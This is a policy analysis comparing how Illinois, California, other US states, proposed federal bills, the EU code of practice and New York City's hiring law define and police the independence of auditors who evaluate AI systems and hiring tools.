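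An early version of Illinois bill SB 315 said little about who could serve as an auditor. State senator John Curran complained to a committee that even a "next-door neighbor" could qualify (CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Amendments then added rules on auditors, and Curran became a co-sponsor. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)).

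The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest in the other party", a phrase the act doesn't define. The phrase clearly covers shares, but it can't cover the audit fee, because the act's next sentence allows the developer to pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.

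It is less clear whether the clause covers other business between the two. The law firm McDermott reads the clause as banning any financial interest except payment for the service (*Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). On that reading, Accenture's joint business with Anthropic might stop it from auditing Anthropic. On a narrower reading, a company that earns money by helping others use Claude has no financial interest in Anthropic itself, so Accenture would qualify.

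The ban applies only to the developer and its own auditor. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic but could audit OpenAI. The auditor must also list the staff who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, but the act doesn't require anyone with a conflict to step aside.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer can redact trade secrets and information that could threaten security or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removed. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the act entitles them only to the redacted version, which makes it hard for them to check whether a redaction was justified.

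The penalty for failing to have an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so skipping the first audit could cost a company no more than having it, not counting harm to its reputation. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who is too lenient.

### California's rules for auditors

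California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. Neither requires developers to have their systems evaluated, but AB 1405 has the most detailed list of ties that disqualify an evaluator of any of these texts.

From 2029, California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with California law to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A registered auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, and it can't evaluate its own work. People working on an audit can't seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client during the audit. Anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject matter at the client in the previous 12 months can't work on it.

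These rules would catch several of the conflicts that AEF-1's checklist misses. If they had applied to METR's assessment of Anthropic, the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the assessment. Accenture would also have more trouble qualifying than it would in Illinois, because this law explicitly mentions business relationships.

The legislature weakened AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. Earlier versions barred an auditor from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor can sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the client days later. Even a wait of a few months would have made it harder for clients to reward lenient auditors with jobs.

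Licensed accountants and accounting firms don't have to follow AB 1405's list if they comply with their own profession's standards. This exemption reasonably avoids duplicate rules, since those standards already cover job offers and self-review. It also means the state accountancy board, not the agency that runs the AI registry, would investigate a complaint against a large accounting firm.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of independent verification organizations, or IVOs. By 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an IVO is free from the assessed party's control and has no "operational or management dependence" on it. The IVO can accept payment from that party at "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.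 Each year it must report changes in its funding that affect its independence.

SB 813 covers AI systems of every kind, so the sepsis alarm's maker could hire an IVO. It might do so because, in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court must treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. But a company that buys an assessment for use in court wants a favourable one. The agency must also set up working groups on the standards that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, but they would be helping to decide who may judge their employers.

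Other states have gone less far. Connecticut's governor signed a law on 2 June 2026 (LegiScan's *CT HB05222*, 2026) that includes a pilot programme companies may choose to join. The law lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs and requires a research institute to evaluate the programme (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues note that a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases, as in California. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would let the attorney general license IVOs and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence from the AI industry.

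### What a fixed fee doesn't fix

A rule against paying by result prevents the crudest form of influence, such as a developer in Illinois promising its auditor a bonus for a clean report. But the developer must hire an auditor every year, and the act doesn't stop it from hiring a different one after a critical report, so the auditor could still lose future fees.

Kalkar and colleagues summarise the Illinois requirement as "financially independent", which could mislead a reader. The act requires that neither party own a stake in the other, but not that the auditor be able to afford to lose the developer as a client. An auditor that gets 90% of its income from one developer would seem to qualify. California's AB 1405 might exclude such an auditor, because it provides only that reasonable compensation is not disqualifying "by itself", which leaves the agency room to object to extreme dependence.

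A legislature could reduce the pressure without creating a fund by making developers appoint an auditor for three years and allowing dismissal only for a stated cause. It could also require a developer that replaces its auditor to disclose any disagreement between them, as American public companies must when they change financial auditors. Neither rule would stop a developer from asking several firms how they would approach the work and hiring the most accommodating as its first auditor.

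### The federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the bill would require large frontier developers to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed by the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that violations would cost developers $1 million each, and that some in the industry objected to an "aggressive auditing regime".

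The two representatives introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It was pending in House committees in September (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. The rules on the auditor's independence match Illinois's almost word for word. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the plan is good enough.

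Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new official in the Department of Commerce would license IVOs and have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding that ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This seems stricter than independence from a single developer, and could cover a stake in an IVO held by that developer's rival. But the bill leaves the definition to the official, and developers would still choose their IVOs. The bill doesn't specify who pays an IVO, but the company that hires one would normally pay it, so an IVO could get all its income from the industry it is supposed to be independent of. The rules would have to specify how much industry income is too much.

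The IVO would have a lot of discretion. For a model to pass, its developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the evaluator puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely, so an evaluator who wants to keep the client could sincerely settle on 1%.

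The industry group TechNet raised a similar objection in Illinois, saying that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is stronger against the federal IVOs, because the Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a company followed its own plan.

The bill has some good safeguards against this pressure. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't get it softened first. Officials could see the full report and challenge excessive redactions in the public version. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives IVOs a reason to report doubtful points. Congress's audit office would also report each year on whether IVOs were independent.

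Lawsuits would add little to these penalties. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless victims can show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. A careless evaluator would therefore risk only its licence. Immunity does have a practical justification, since no small evaluator could pay for a disaster and few would accept the work if they might have to.

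The FRONTIER Act would also displace some state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois act among them. Illinois would lose its audit requirement, but the federal penalties would be much larger, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO |
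|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Enacted; registry by 2029 | Enacted; criteria by 2028 | Introduced July 2026 | Introduced July 2026 |
| Compulsory for developers | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, for the largest |
| Who selects | Developer | Not specified | Not specified | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Payment by developer | Allowed, if not tied to the result | Allowed, if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, if not tied to the result | Allowed, if not tied to the result | Not specified |
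| Disqualifying ties | Financial interest of either in the other | Any tie likely to impair independence; job talks; own work; some recent employment | Operational or management dependence; control | Financial interest of either in the other | Left to regulations |
| Who approves the evaluator | Nobody | State registers, without endorsing | State designates | Nobody | Department of Commerce |
| Publication | Redacted report | None required | IVO's yearly report on itself to agency and legislature | Redacted report | Redacted report; officials can see all of it |
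| Main penalty | Fine on developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Auditor's removal from registry | IVO's loss of designation | Fine on developer, up to $1 million a day | The same fine; IVO can lose its licence |

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress when Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

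Kalkar and colleagues object to the bill's threshold for government action, a risk of killing 50 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage. They argue that this focus lets developers decide which harms count and leaves out more common ones. That is a fair criticism of the field, but it applies almost equally to the FRONTIER Act, which sets nearly the same threshold. The important difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model first, and the developer would then have to challenge the order.

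The lack of a licence matters more for conflicts of interest, because no official would check an evaluator's funding before it started work or be able to stop it from evaluating later. Licensing can also shut out newcomers, and political appointees could use it to favour friendly evaluators. But a developer that drafts the rules for its own evaluators has an interest in keeping those rules loose, whatever its reasons for a particular clause.

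### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) is a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026. Under the accord, developers should monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to test whether the controls work. An independent committee of each developer's board should oversee the findings and the response.

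On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the internal controls that the auditors will check are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

Desai complains that the accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments, but the complaint is correct. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Anthropic could apparently satisfy the accord by naming Accenture as its evaluator. A company in a hurry is also likely to choose a firm it already works with, because that firm has passed its security checks.

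### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess the most capable general-purpose models for large-scale risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows how to comply. Most of the leading Western developers signed at least the chapter on safety, but Meta refused.

Developers that sign the safety chapter must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own tests, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. They are also excused if they search early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified. In that case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk.

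To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, adequate security and a willingness to protect confidential information. Under the code, they should also be financially and operationally independent of the developer, and free from its control when they reach conclusions. This goes further than the Illinois ban on financial interests, because an evaluator can depend on a client without owning any of its shares. But the code sets no limit on how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer. No public authority approves these evaluators, unlike the notified bodies that certify medical devices, so the developer decides whether the evaluator it has chosen is independent enough.

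The exception for failed searches is sensible while evaluators are scarce. It could also reward a developer for offering a low fee, a tight deadline or strict limits on publication, since good evaluators would turn the work down and the search would fail. The Commission could discourage this by asking to see the terms the developer offered.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest experience with a legal definition of an independent AI auditor. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers can't use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, but the law doesn't set a score a tool must reach.

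The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Employers and vendors choose and pay their own auditors, and the fee doesn't disqualify an auditor. On paper, this definition is more careful than Illinois's, but neither addresses repeat business.

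The definition mattered less than expected, because few employers published an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, a condition that the city's rules interpret narrowly. An employer that says its managers give the score no more weight than an interview can decide that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can't tell whether it is right.

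For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved with these audits. The interviewees disagreed widely about what makes an auditor legitimate, and the researchers found that people calling themselves auditors played four different roles. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The researchers concluded that the city had defined key terms so unclearly that auditors, vendors and employers were in effect deciding what the law meant. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but the small number of published audits suggests the law had not created a working system.

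Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about these hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the right department. Rejected applicants were unlikely to complain because they rarely knew that software had scored them.

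Illinois should avoid the worst of this. Its law applies above fixed levels of computing power and revenue, so a developer can't escape it by changing how it describes a model's use, and the attorney general will have only a handful of companies to check. California's AB 1405 is more at risk because the agency investigates auditors after somebody reports them. A client that got a favourable audit won't complain, and the public may never see the report. Complaints are most likely to come from an auditor's own employees, whom the law does protect from retaliation.
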